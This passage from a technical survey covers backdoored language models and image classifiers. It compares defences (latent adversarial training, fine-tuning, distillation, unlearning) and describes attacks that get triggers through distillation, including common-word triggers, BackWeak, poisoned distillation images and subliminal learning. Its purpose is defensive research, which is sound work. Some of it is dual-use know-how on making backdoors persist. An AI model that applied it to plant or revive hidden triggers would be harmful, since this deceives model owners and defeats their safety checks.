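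Fine-tuning did best of the four repairs on average, but it left the Llama 3 models much less able to refuse harmful requests without the trigger. Before treatment, the backdoored Llama 3 models complied with 86.5% of harmful requests that had the trigger and 2.6% of those without it. After fine-tuning, they complied with 51.9% in both cases. In another model, Vicuna, fine-tuning lowered compliance to about 2% with or without the trigger. Measuring compliance only on requests with the trigger would miss the loss of safety in Llama 3.

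### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training failed on the sleeper agents because its search for inputs that cause bad behaviour did not find the trigger. *Latent adversarial training* instead searches for changes to the model's internal activations that cause bad behaviour. Any trigger can only cause the payload by changing these activations, so a defender may be able to reproduce the change without knowing the trigger.

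Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part $f$, which turns a prompt $x$ into internal activity, and a later part $g$, which turns the activity into an answer. For each prompt, they have a good answer $y$ and a bad answer $\tilde y$. They first look for a limited disturbance $\delta$ that makes the bad answer as likely as possible:

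$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big).$$

They then adjust the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite the disturbance:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big).$$

In practice, they disturb four layers at once, spaced evenly through the network.

They tested the method on the five Llama 2 models from the trigger-finding contest that Rando and colleagues organised. For comparison, they also trained the models without any disturbance, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely. The contest's safety model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table shows three of the five models.

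| Trigger | Before treatment, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and latent training, with trigger | DPO and latent training, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone did little for some models and made one backdoor stronger. Adding latent training improved the scores considerably and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. It usually worked slightly better when the defenders added approximate triggers from the contest's third-placed team, so a search that fails to find the exact trigger can still help.

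The backdoors partly remained in all three models, whose answers were still less safe with the trigger than without it. The gap was nearly four points for "ILoveAppleJuice", where the treated model scored worse with the trigger than the original model did without it (3.36). The other two treated models gave safer answers with the trigger than the original models did without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That goes beyond their evidence, since they did not apply it to Hubinger's models, and all of theirs had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The defender also needs a rough idea of the payload. In their experiments, the defenders knew that it was compliance with harmful requests and had plenty of examples of harmful text. If a backdoor instead made the model advertise invented products, as in TrojAI's later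 language-model round, the same examples would train the model to resist the wrong behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe the method as difficult to tune.

### Robustness to adversarial examples

Developers also use adversarial training to protect models without backdoors from adversarial examples. They look for small changes to each training input that cause a mistake, and train the model to give the right answer anyway. Resistance to these changes is little evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a trigger can be a much larger change than the ones the training covers. A classifier might withstand every slight change in brightness and still respond to a bright yellow square. TrojAI's organisers planted working backdoors even in models they had trained to resist adversarial examples.

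Adversarial training may even make poisoning easier. Weng, Lee and Wu reported in 2020 that image classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to backdoors than ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that adversarial training discourages models from relying on faint patterns, so they depend more on conspicuous features such as a trigger patch. Gao and colleagues later found that the effect depends on how the images are changed during training, and that moving or distorting parts of an image gave notable protection against patch triggers.

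Robustness in language models usually means resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent training with another form of adversarial training in Llama 3 and reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 19.7% to 0.9%. They used other models for the backdoor experiments, so the results don't show whether a model that resists jailbreaks is less likely to have a backdoor.

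### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate on the known trigger can mean that the model has lost the backdoor, or that the backdoor remains but the trigger no longer activates it. Further training sometimes reveals which. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the backdoor disappeared or greatly weakened in several runs, then returned while the replicators continued the same treatment on the same kind of clean data. They could not predict when this would happen. It happened at low learning rates as well as high ones, so unstable training does not fully explain it. A defender who stopped training before the backdoor returned would have recorded the treatment as successful.

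Huang and colleagues found remains of backdoors inside models that behaved well. They used a technique that estimates, layer by layer, which words a model's internal activity makes more likely. In a treated model, the original trigger no longer led to a money transfer, but words connected with recognising it were still among the ten most likely at several layers. When the defender's training made the agent announce and refuse, three models still recognised the defender's own trigger every time. A model can therefore still detect a trigger after it has stopped acting on it, and an attacker might only need to restore the response.

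In 2024, Min and colleagues retrained image classifiers that several defences had apparently cleaned, and a very small number of poisoned examples quickly restored the backdoors. Zhu and colleagues, also in 2024, left the treated models unchanged and found that slightly altering the trigger often reactivated backdoors that tests with the original trigger would have missed.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) activate a backdoor with triggers that look nothing like the original. They compare a model's internal activity on inputs with and without the known trigger to find a direction associated with the backdoor. They then search for other patterns that push the activity in that direction and produce the attacker's answer. They report a proof that training a backdoor inevitably creates such alternative triggers, and experiments in which alternatives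 still worked after a defence had neutralised the original.

Abad and colleagues conclude that defences should target this internal direction. Their method of estimating it requires inputs that contain a working trigger, which an owner who only suspects that a model has a backdoor does not have.

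## How distillation can drop a trigger, and the experiments that show it

Retraining starts from the suspect model's weights, so any part of a backdoor that training doesn't overwrite remains. Distillation can avoid this. The owner trains a second model, the student, to imitate the answers of the suspect model, the teacher, and then discards the teacher. In the usual form, the student gets the teacher's answers to a set of inputs but none of its weights, so a backdoor can reach the student only by affecting those answers.

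### What the student learns from

A classifier or language model computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each possible class or next token $k$. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

With the temperature $T$ at 1, as in this standard formula, scores of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 4, the same scores become about 57%, 27% and 16%. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that these softer outputs keep more information about how the teacher relates one class to another.

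The student's training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the distillation inputs $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_k p_k^{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_k^{\text{teacher}}(x)}{p_k^{\text{student}}(x)}\right].$$

This loss is zero if the models agree on every input, and positive otherwise. For a language model, it also covers every token position in the answer. The owner doesn't need correct answers, because the teacher supplies the targets.

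De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distinguish three forms of distillation for language models. Training on text the teacher wrote requires only query access. Matching the teacher's probabilities requires its logits, and matching its internal features requires white-box access.

A backdoor has more ways to reach the student when the student is trained to match more of the teacher. Suppose part of a trigger raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.1% to 2%. In sampled text, the wrong answer appears in about one in 50 prompts containing that part, and an owner who reads the answers could delete it. If the student matches the teacher's probabilities, it learns from the raised probability on every such prompt, even when the text looks normal. If it matches the teacher's features, it could even learn internal activity that has not yet affected any output.

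### Why the student may never learn the trigger

If no distillation input contains the trigger, the loss compares the student only with the teacher's baseline behaviour $p^b$, never with the attacker's target behaviour $p^t$. A clean teacher with the same baseline would give the student the same training.

This argument applies however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. Even if the teacher contains the signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, a student that matches the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs gets no information about the check.

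The argument needs three conditions:

- No distillation input evokes the payload. An owner who distils on logged customer prompts may violate this, because an attacker can send prompts that contain the trigger. The teacher would then write the poisoned examples itself.
- The student has no backdoor at the start. If it is an exact copy of the teacher, the loss is already zero and training changes nothing.
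- The trigger is unrelated to the data, so that ordinary inputs don't shift the teacher's probabilities towards the payload. A teacher that responds to fragments of its trigger may violate this, because ordinary inputs can contain those fragments.

An owner can choose a trusted student but can't fully check the other two conditions without knowing the trigger. Reading the teacher's answers may expose a conspicuous payload, but it won't reveal a small shift in probabilities.

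Even under ideal conditions, distillation removes only behaviour that doesn't show up in the teacher's answers to the distillation inputs. Natural trojans can survive because the student may learn the same shortcuts from the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs.

### Defensive distillation was a different method

Papernot and colleagues proposed "defensive distillation" in 2016 to protect networks against adversarial examples. They trained one network at a high temperature and a second on its soft outputs, then used the second at a temperature of 1. Its outputs barely responded to small changes in the input, so many attacks lacked the gradients they needed. Carlini and Wagner soon broke the defence with attacks that overcame this problem.

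Their result is weak evidence about whether distillation drops triggers, because a student can have accidental weaknesses of its own but can get a planted backdoor only from its teacher's outputs. A student that has lost its teacher's backdoor may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Early experiments on image classifiers

The best-known early method keeps the suspect model and uses distillation to repair it. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, first fine-tune a copy of the suspect for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the clean training set. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original suspect becomes the student. The student trains on correct labels while also matching the teacher's *attention maps*, which show how strongly a layer responds to each region of the image. If $F_i$ is the activity in channel $i$ of a layer, the map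 is $A = \sum_i |F_i|^2$, and the matching loss for that layer is

$$\left\lVert \frac{A^{\text{teacher}}}{\lVert A^{\text{teacher}} \rVert_2} - \frac{A^{\text{student}}}{\lVert A^{\text{student}} \rVert_2} \right\rVert_2.$$

Li and colleagues suggest that this works because the map adds up all the channels, so training can also adjust backdoor neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The argument about missing signals doesn't explain the result, since the student starts with the backdoor. The teacher doesn't have to be fully clean. Teachers that had only been fine-tuned still had an average attack success rate of 37%, but the students that learned from them ended at 7%. When the untreated model taught the fine-tuned one instead, the rate fell only slightly.

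Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, use a method closer to ordinary distillation. The teacher is the suspect model, and the student is a copy of it with about a fifth of the weights replaced by random values, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in some of the last ones. They then train the student to match the teacher's probabilities on 2,500 clean, unlabeled images. They reason that clean images don't activate the backdoor, and that the random weights break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

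The table gives averages over six attacks, with attack success rate first and clean accuracy second. Pang and colleagues also tested the older method.

| Treatment | Li and colleagues, mostly CIFAR-10 | Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Pang and colleagues, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% / 83.5% | 97.2% / 92.7% | 97.5% / 97.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% / 80.6% | 21.3% / 92.0% | 54.9% / 99.8% |
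| Neural Attention Distillation | 7.2% / 80.8% | 11.3% / 91.8% | 31.8% / 99.8% |
| Partly random student, no labels | not tested | 3.7% / 91.6% | 0.5% / 97.1% |

Neural Attention Distillation did worse when other researchers tested it. On traffic signs, one trigger still had a 97% success rate after distillation, although Pang and colleagues had made this trigger, a wave pattern over the whole image, unusually strong. On CIFAR-10, an attack that poisons images without changing their labels still succeeded 53% of the time. In the original experiments, Li and colleagues set the strength of the matching separately for each attack. They suggest that an owner increase it until clean accuracy falls too far, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the owner may still get worse results than their headline ones.

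Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, likewise found that the original method left a non-negligible attack success rate and reduced accuracy. Their version also matches the relations between attention maps. They report that, in the best case, it reduced attack success by 94.85% compared with the original method.

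Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result is close to what a clean model would achieve. If its errors were spread evenly, a clean ten-class classifier with 91.6% accuracy would put roughly 0.9% of images into the attacker's class. The treated models put 3.7% of triggered images there on average, but 9.9% when the trigger was a slight warping of the image. With twice as many unlabelled images, the rate for the warping trigger rose to 16.7%.

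The choice of images mattered far more when they came from outside the original data. When Pang and colleagues treated CIFAR-10 models, which recognise animals and vehicles, using photographs of traffic signs, the warping trigger still worked 84% of the time. With images from Tiny-ImageNet, a more varied collection, a trigger made of random noise still worked 62% of the time. For three faint triggers, adding more images of this kind made the backdoor more persistent.

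Pang and colleagues suspect that simple signs set off the warping behaviour and that some web images contain noise resembling the triggers. If so, the inputs were not clean in the sense the argument requires, although nobody had poisoned them. Alternatively, the student may never have lost the backdoor completely, since it keeps four-fifths of the suspect model's weights. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Starting the student from entirely random weights or from a trusted model would have been a clearer test.

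### Six backdoored language models

De Muri and colleagues ran that cleaner test on language models. Their teachers were six Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored to comply with harmful requests. For each teacher, they trained a clean student, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. They then sent teachers and students 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger, and had a language model judge the answers.

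| Trigger | Teacher: without / with trigger | Student: without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The made-up word "BadMagic" | 2.7% / 23.3% | 3.0% / 0.7% |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | 5.0% / 10.3% | 4.3% / 4.3% |
| All three of these together | 5.3% / 36.7% | 4.3% / 3.7% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 4.7% / 21.0% | 3.7% / 5.7% |
| A mention of OpenAI as a topic | 3.3% / 19.3% | 2.0% / 5.0% |
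| "SUDO" at the end of the request | 12.7% / 93.3% | 1.3% / 2.0% |

The trigger did not increase the rate of harmful answers in three of the six students, and increased it by at most three percentage points in the others. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the triggers, whose words occur in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all. The teachers' answers therefore contained almost no information about the backdoor.

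However, five of the six teachers had weak backdoors. Their triggers worked between 10% and 37% of the time, and the weakest raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.3 percentage points. With 300 requests, the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 4% is about three points, so the weakest teacher's student could have inherited half of the backdoor's effect without the test clearly showing it.

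The "SUDO" model is the strongest evidence in the table that distillation can drop a trigger. The trigger worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher, but the student complied with only six of 300 triggered requests, which puts the 95% upper bound on its true compliance rate at about 4%. The student did learn from its teacher, since its MMLU score dropped to 0.38, the same as the teacher's, compared with 0.46 for the clean model.

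What the student copies also depends on the distillation inputs. In the same pair of models, the teacher complied with 12.7% of harmful requests that had no trigger, and the student with 1.3%. Alpaca consists mainly of harmless instructions, so the student probably saw few examples of the teacher complying with harmful requests and kept its own safety training. This may also explain some of the protection against the triggered payload. The test doesn't show whether distillation would drop a payload closer to everyday requests, such as an advertisement or a flaw in generated code.

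De Muri and colleagues warn against relying on these results, because they later built a trigger from common words that does pass to the student.

### A small clean teacher for a large suspect

An owner can also reverse the roles and have a trusted model teach the suspect model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, train a small, clean language model such as BERT on the owner's task. The large backdoored model then learns from it through LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. The large model is trained to predict the correct labels, match the teacher's output probabilities, and bring its final internal features closer to the teacher's.

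On a sentiment task, a trigger made of the rare characters "mn" worked between 93% and 100% of the time after ordinary clean training with LoRA. Adding the small teacher cut this to between 2% and 7% in the three models tested, with practically no loss of accuracy. The defence worked less well on a harder task, sorting news articles by topic. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the treated models still produced the payload 16% to 47% of the time.

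Zhao and colleagues also trained the models without parts of the training objective. The trigger in this comparison was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and the table gives the attack success rate.

| Training objective | LLaMA 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and output matching | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and feature matching | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
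| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Matching a clean teacher's outputs did little to remove the backdoor. This is consistent with the mechanism, because a student that already has the backdoor gives nearly right answers on clean inputs from the start, which leaves little to correct. Feature matching accounted for most of the removal, probably because it forces the large student to represent each text as the small teacher does, even where their answers already agree.

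The treatment is much more useful for narrow tasks than for a general assistant. The owner needs the suspect model's weights, clean training data, and a trusted small model that can already do the task, and no small, clean model could teach everything that people use a large assistant for. Most of the experiments were on classification. Zhao and colleagues also reduced attack success rates to 0.19% for summaries and about 3% for mathematical problems, but they tested only one model and one type of trigger for each.

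### Distillation after unlearning

The most direct evidence on how the student's starting weights affect the result comes from research on unlearning, the removal of a known ability from a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

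Both students learned to match the oracle almost perfectly, so tests of their outputs would have shown hardly any difference. Lee and colleagues then trained each on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been able to process Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, gave the same pattern.

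An oracle isn't available in practice, because building one means removing all the unwanted text and training from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three existing unlearning methods to the original model and used the resulting models as teachers. The unlearned models soon recovered the lost ability when trained on it again. Students that started from random weights and learned from these teachers were much more resistant, in some cases nearly as resistant as the oracle.

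Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and letting it recover by distillation. With suppressed weights $\theta$ and random noise $N$, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

A larger $\alpha$ erases more of the old model, which makes the lost ability harder to relearn but requires more training. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation. The method did less well when Lee and colleagues tried to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an existing 2-billion-parameter model. Its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between lost knowledge and resistance. The team blames insufficient training, since it distilled on only 0.015% as much text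 as pretraining had used.

These experiments support the condition that the student must start without the backdoor. They also suggest a remedy for backdoors that later training revives, because a student that starts from random weights has no trace of the backdoor to restore. But Lee and colleagues removed abilities they could name and had examples of, and they tested for relearning, not for hidden triggers. Their distillation text included Korean, so the student was trained directly on how the teacher handled the unwanted subject. A student of a backdoored model gets no such training on the trigger, so its response to the trigger depends on how it generalises from other inputs.

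## Experiments in which a trigger passes through distillation

De Muri and colleagues' six backdoored teachers did not pass on their triggers because the trigger words were rare in the distillation prompts. An attacker who expects the model to be distilled can choose words that are common in those prompts. De Muri and colleagues therefore built a trigger from three words that are each common in a public set of instructions but rarely occur in the same instruction. For the Alpaca set, they used "following", "given" and "sentence". By their count, each word occurred in about 3,800 to 5,400 instructions, and all three occurred together in only 128.

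### Why common words can carry a trigger

The teacher reliably produces the payload only when all three words are present, but each word alone makes the payload slightly more likely. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities learns these small increases from thousands of prompts. It may then have a high probability of producing the payload when given the full trigger, even though the full trigger rarely appeared in its training prompts.

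A simplified model shows how this could work. Let $p$ be the probability of the payload and $k$ the number of trigger words in the prompt, and suppose that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -7 + 3k.$$

With no trigger word, the payload has a probability of 0.09%. One word raises this to 1.8%, two to 27% and all three to 88%. A student can learn both the baseline logit of −7 and the increase of 3 per trigger word from prompts with at most one trigger word. If it adds the increases as the teacher does, it will respond to all three words in the same way. Real models are less regular, but their logits are sums of many contributions, so small effects can add up. A trigger that works like a digital signature has no such partial effects.

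De Muri and colleagues tested two payloads, replying in French and complying with harmful requests. They chose the trigger words with Alpaca in mind and also distilled on Alpaca. Each table cell gives the payload's rate without the trigger, then with it.

| Payload | Teacher and student | Teacher: without / with | Student: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| French replies | Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 2.8% / 82.9% | 1.7% / 49.7% |
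| French replies | Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 4.1% / 89.8% | 1.9% / 62.8% |
| French replies | Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 4.1% / 89.8% | 3.3% / 68.6% |
| Harmful compliance | Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 4.3% / 98.4% | 45.3% / 63.3% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 3.1% / 96.3% | 5.1% / 25.3% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 4.0% / 98.1% | 21.1% / 20.7% |

The French backdoor passed to all three student models. They replied in French to between half and two-thirds of prompts with the trigger, and to fewer than 4% of prompts without it.

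The results for harmful requests are weaker than the attack success rates suggest. The Mistral student complied with about 21% of requests whether or not they contained the trigger, so it had lost some of its refusals but had not learned the backdoor. The Qwen student had lost even more refusals, and the trigger raised its compliance by 18 percentage points. Only the Llama 2 student kept most of its refusals and also responded to the trigger, which raised its compliance by 20 points. Distillation can weaken refusals even when the teacher is clean. De Muri and colleagues also tested Llama 3 models, in which students of clean teachers complied with about 10% of harmful requests after distillation on most datasets and about 20% after distillation on mathematical problems.

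An owner could notice the French backdoor before distilling. If the teachers replied in French to ordinary distillation prompts as often as they did in the test without the trigger, an owner who read 100 answers would have a 94% to 98% chance of seeing at least one French reply. Deleting the French replies might still leave the probability of French slightly raised on the other prompts.

De Muri and colleagues tested whether the individual words carry the signal by removing every instruction with a trigger word from Alpaca, then restoring these instructions in stages. The trigger became more effective in the student as more instructions were restored. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, which were by far the most numerous. The training set also grew at each stage, which may explain part of the increase. In a separate test, a second pass through the data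 raised the trigger's success rate on harmful requests from 12.8% to 23.9%, but further passes had no clear effect.

De Muri and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the owner's training settings, but its success rate on harmful requests ranged from 11% to 79%. The highest figure came from the fastest full training, which also cut the student's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 0.60 to 0.38. With the slowest training, French replies to the trigger fell to 28% and the MMLU score did not drop. A student that moves less towards its teacher may pick up less of the backdoor, but it presumably also learns less of what the owner wanted.

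### Data the attacker did not expect

An attacker may guess wrongly which data the owner will use for distillation. De Muri and colleagues simulated this with a teacher whose trigger words they had chosen for the Alpaca dataset. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The last column gives the rate of harmful compliance for a student of a clean teacher.

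| Distillation data | French replies: without / with | Harmful compliance: without / with | Clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.9% / 62.8% | 1.9% / 23.9% | 10% |
| ShareGPT (real conversations) | 3.5% / 13.4% | 2.2% / 7.8% | 9% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 1.9% / 50.2% | 2.3% / 8.9% | 9% |
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 0.2% / 10.6% | 15.8% / 24.0% | 20% |

The French backdoor passed to the student on all four datasets, though much less often on conversations and mathematics. De Muri and colleagues attribute the transfer to common English words that occur in every dataset. The trigger also increased compliance with harmful requests on all four datasets, but on ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca it only reached about the level of a student with a clean teacher, so the backdoor would be of little use to an attacker in those two cases.

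An attacker can prepare for several datasets by planting several triggers. Triggers chosen for Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca raised harmful compliance to 60% after distillation on ShareGPT and to 37% on CodeAlpaca. But the rate on Alpaca fell from 24% to 17%, so preparing for more datasets can weaken the attack on an individual dataset.

### Backdoors designed for image students

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive distillation in image classifiers, which have no common words to exploit. In 2021, Ge and colleagues trained a stand-in student alongside the teacher and adjusted the trigger until it worked on both. According to De Muri and colleagues, this attack requires the attacker to know exactly which data the owner will use. Cheng and colleagues extended the idea to text classifiers in 2024, with the same assumption.

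Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, rebuilt the attack by Ge and colleagues, whose code was not public. On CIFAR-10, the trigger moved 94% of images into the attacker's class in a clean model, and between 85% and 97% in clean students. It was therefore largely an adversarial example that works on most images, and it could work on a student even if no backdoor had passed from the teacher. When Wang and Zhao weakened the trigger until clean models no longer responded to it, it worked on at most 19% of images in the students and 8% in the teacher.

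On larger photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, the rebuilt trigger had almost no effect on clean models, and the students did inherit the backdoor. But planting the backdoor reduced the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%, which any owner would notice. Wang and Zhao used a fainter trigger than Ge and colleagues had, which may have caused some of this drop.

They raise the same objection to SCAR, an attack that Y. Chen, B. Li and colleagues published in 2025. Its trigger is meant to work only in the student, so that testing the teacher would not reveal it. In a simplified version without the stand-in student, the trigger worked on more than half of the images in the student only when it was strong enough to fool a clean teacher too. This suggests that the attack trains the teacher to resist an adversarial example that still fools the student, but the full method may do more than the simplified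 one.

Wang and Zhao's own attack, also called BackWeak, doesn't use a stand-in student. The attacker starts with an honestly trained teacher and slowly fine-tunes it to respond to a faint pattern that has almost no effect on clean models. The attacker doesn't need to know the student's architecture or the distillation method, and uses images from a source similar to the owner's, without having any of the owner's images.

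The experiments covered three student architectures and three distillation methods. The trigger's success rate in the students was 61% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 99% on the ImageNet classes. These students were at most about three percentage points less accurate than students of clean teachers. A plain white square of 5 by 5 pixels also passed to CIFAR-10 students, with a success rate of 75% to 91%.

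The square trigger's survival is hard to reconcile with the simple argument that clean distillation data removes a trigger, since the owner's images contained no planted squares. Wang and Zhao suggest that slow fine-tuning links the backdoor to features the teacher uses for its normal task, which slightly changes its outputs on ordinary images. A student that copies these changes may develop similar features and so respond similarly to the trigger.

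Two of their experiments support this explanation. When they fine-tuned the teacher a hundred times faster, the attack success rate stayed at 100% in the teacher but fell from at least 97% to about 4% in students. So a backdoor's success in the teacher does not predict whether a student will inherit it. They also lowered the distillation temperature from 5 to 1, which cut the attack success rate from 97% to 21%, as expected if the backdoor passes through small differences in the probabilities of unlikely classes.

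Students that copy the teacher's internal features are open to another attack. Chen and colleagues uploaded a backdoored classifier to the public repository Hugging Face, downloaded it from a second account and distilled its features into a smaller model. The trigger still worked in the smaller model. They had tied it to the teacher's middle layers, so a student trained to copy those layers could learn it directly.

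### Poisoned inputs and a clean teacher

A student can acquire a backdoor from distillation even when its teacher is clean, if an attacker can add images to the distillation data. Ordinary poisoning has little effect, however, because the clean teacher still assigns images containing the trigger to their true class. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. The attack worked nearly every time when the student learned only from the labels in the poisoned data, but its success rate was close to zero when the student learned only from the teacher's outputs.

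Ma and colleagues used adversarial examples to plant a backdoor in a student distilled from a clean teacher. They altered pictures of deer until the teacher classified them as frogs, added a small white square to each and checked that the teacher still classified them as frogs. The student then learned from the teacher's wrong answers. Because the square was the only feature that all the altered pictures shared, the student learned to associate it with frogs.

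They then tested the student on unaltered pictures of deer with the square. When the training pictures had been altered in one common way, the student classified 99% of these deer as frogs, even when it had learned only from the teacher's outputs. Students distilled on clean data did so 3% to 4% of the time. When the training pictures had been altered in another way, students classified only 6% to 13% of the deer as frogs, probably because they had learned to recognise the alteration instead of the square.

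The main experiment used as many poisoned pictures as there were deer in the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 out of 50,000. Replacing only a tenth of the deer, or 1% of the whole set, still gave a success rate of about 75%. The attacker must be able to query the teacher to check each picture, and generally also needs its weights to make the more effective alterations.

A similar attack on a ten-class subset of ImageNet used generated pictures that looked partway between a Chihuahua and an Egyptian cat. The square made the students classify 90% to 98% of Chihuahuas as cats. However, it also made vision transformers distilled on clean data classify 19% to 39% of Chihuahuas as cats, so the attack did not cause all of these errors. Ma and colleagues tested only one pair of classes on each dataset.

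Distillation can also give an agent a backdoor. Huang and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues (2026) in which an attacker poisoned what a teacher agent observed while it produced training examples for a student. The student learned a backdoor that leaked data.

### Distillation without the original data

Some owners can't get data like the teacher's, for example because it consists of medical images. *Data-free distillation* creates substitute inputs. In one common form, a generator $P$ looks for images on which the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ disagree most, and the student then learns the teacher's answers to them:

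$$\max_P\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\right].$$

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, point out that this search can find the trigger. The student has no backdoor at first, so the two models strongly disagree on images that contain the trigger. The generator may therefore produce such images as training data for the student, in which case the owner has, in effect, carried out trigger inversion by accident.

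In one experiment, researchers distilled ten backdoored CIFAR-10 teachers with three data-free methods. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten triggers had a success rate above 90% in the student. When they distilled on 10,000 genuine, clean images instead, every trigger's success rate was below 18%.

One of the three methods uses small patches cut from a single large photograph instead of a generator, and two triggers still worked in at least 99.6% of cases. Hong and colleagues conclude that a teacher's outputs can pass on a backdoor even if the images contain no trigger. They also note that one of these triggers looks like random noise, so an altered patch may happen to resemble it. Pang and colleagues had similar trouble when they repaired models with images from a different collection.

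### Information hidden in unrelated outputs

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to like owls, even after the researchers filtered out any reference to the trait. The researchers did not see this effect when the teacher and student had different base models.

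A short calculation shows why the starting model matters. Suppose both models start from the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the output for some input changes with each weight. On that input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

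$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, so the student can acquire teacher traits unrelated to that input. If the student starts from different weights, moving in the direction $\Delta$ may not have the same effect, and the argument fails.

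The calculation also suggests a limit for backdoors. Let $\Delta_b$ be the part of $\Delta$ that creates the backdoor. If it has no effect on the outputs for the distillation inputs, then $J\Delta_b = 0$, and the step has no component in that direction:

$$\Delta_b^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = (J\Delta_b)^{\top}(J\Delta) = 0.$$

Sharing a base model with the teacher would then not be enough for the student to inherit the backdoor. This conclusion covers only a single small step, but it agrees with what happened with the six older backdoors. The student failed to learn most of them, although it also came from the Llama 2 family.

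A backdoor can also pass to a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. The French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral slightly more often than to another Llama 2 model. Choosing a student with a different base model can guard against subliminal learning, but it does not protect against triggers made of common words.

De Muri and colleagues also point out that a backdoored teacher mostly behaves normally on the distillation prompts. In work on subliminal learning, by contrast, the teacher shows the trait all the time, so its answers already carry it in some form and a user might be able to detect it.

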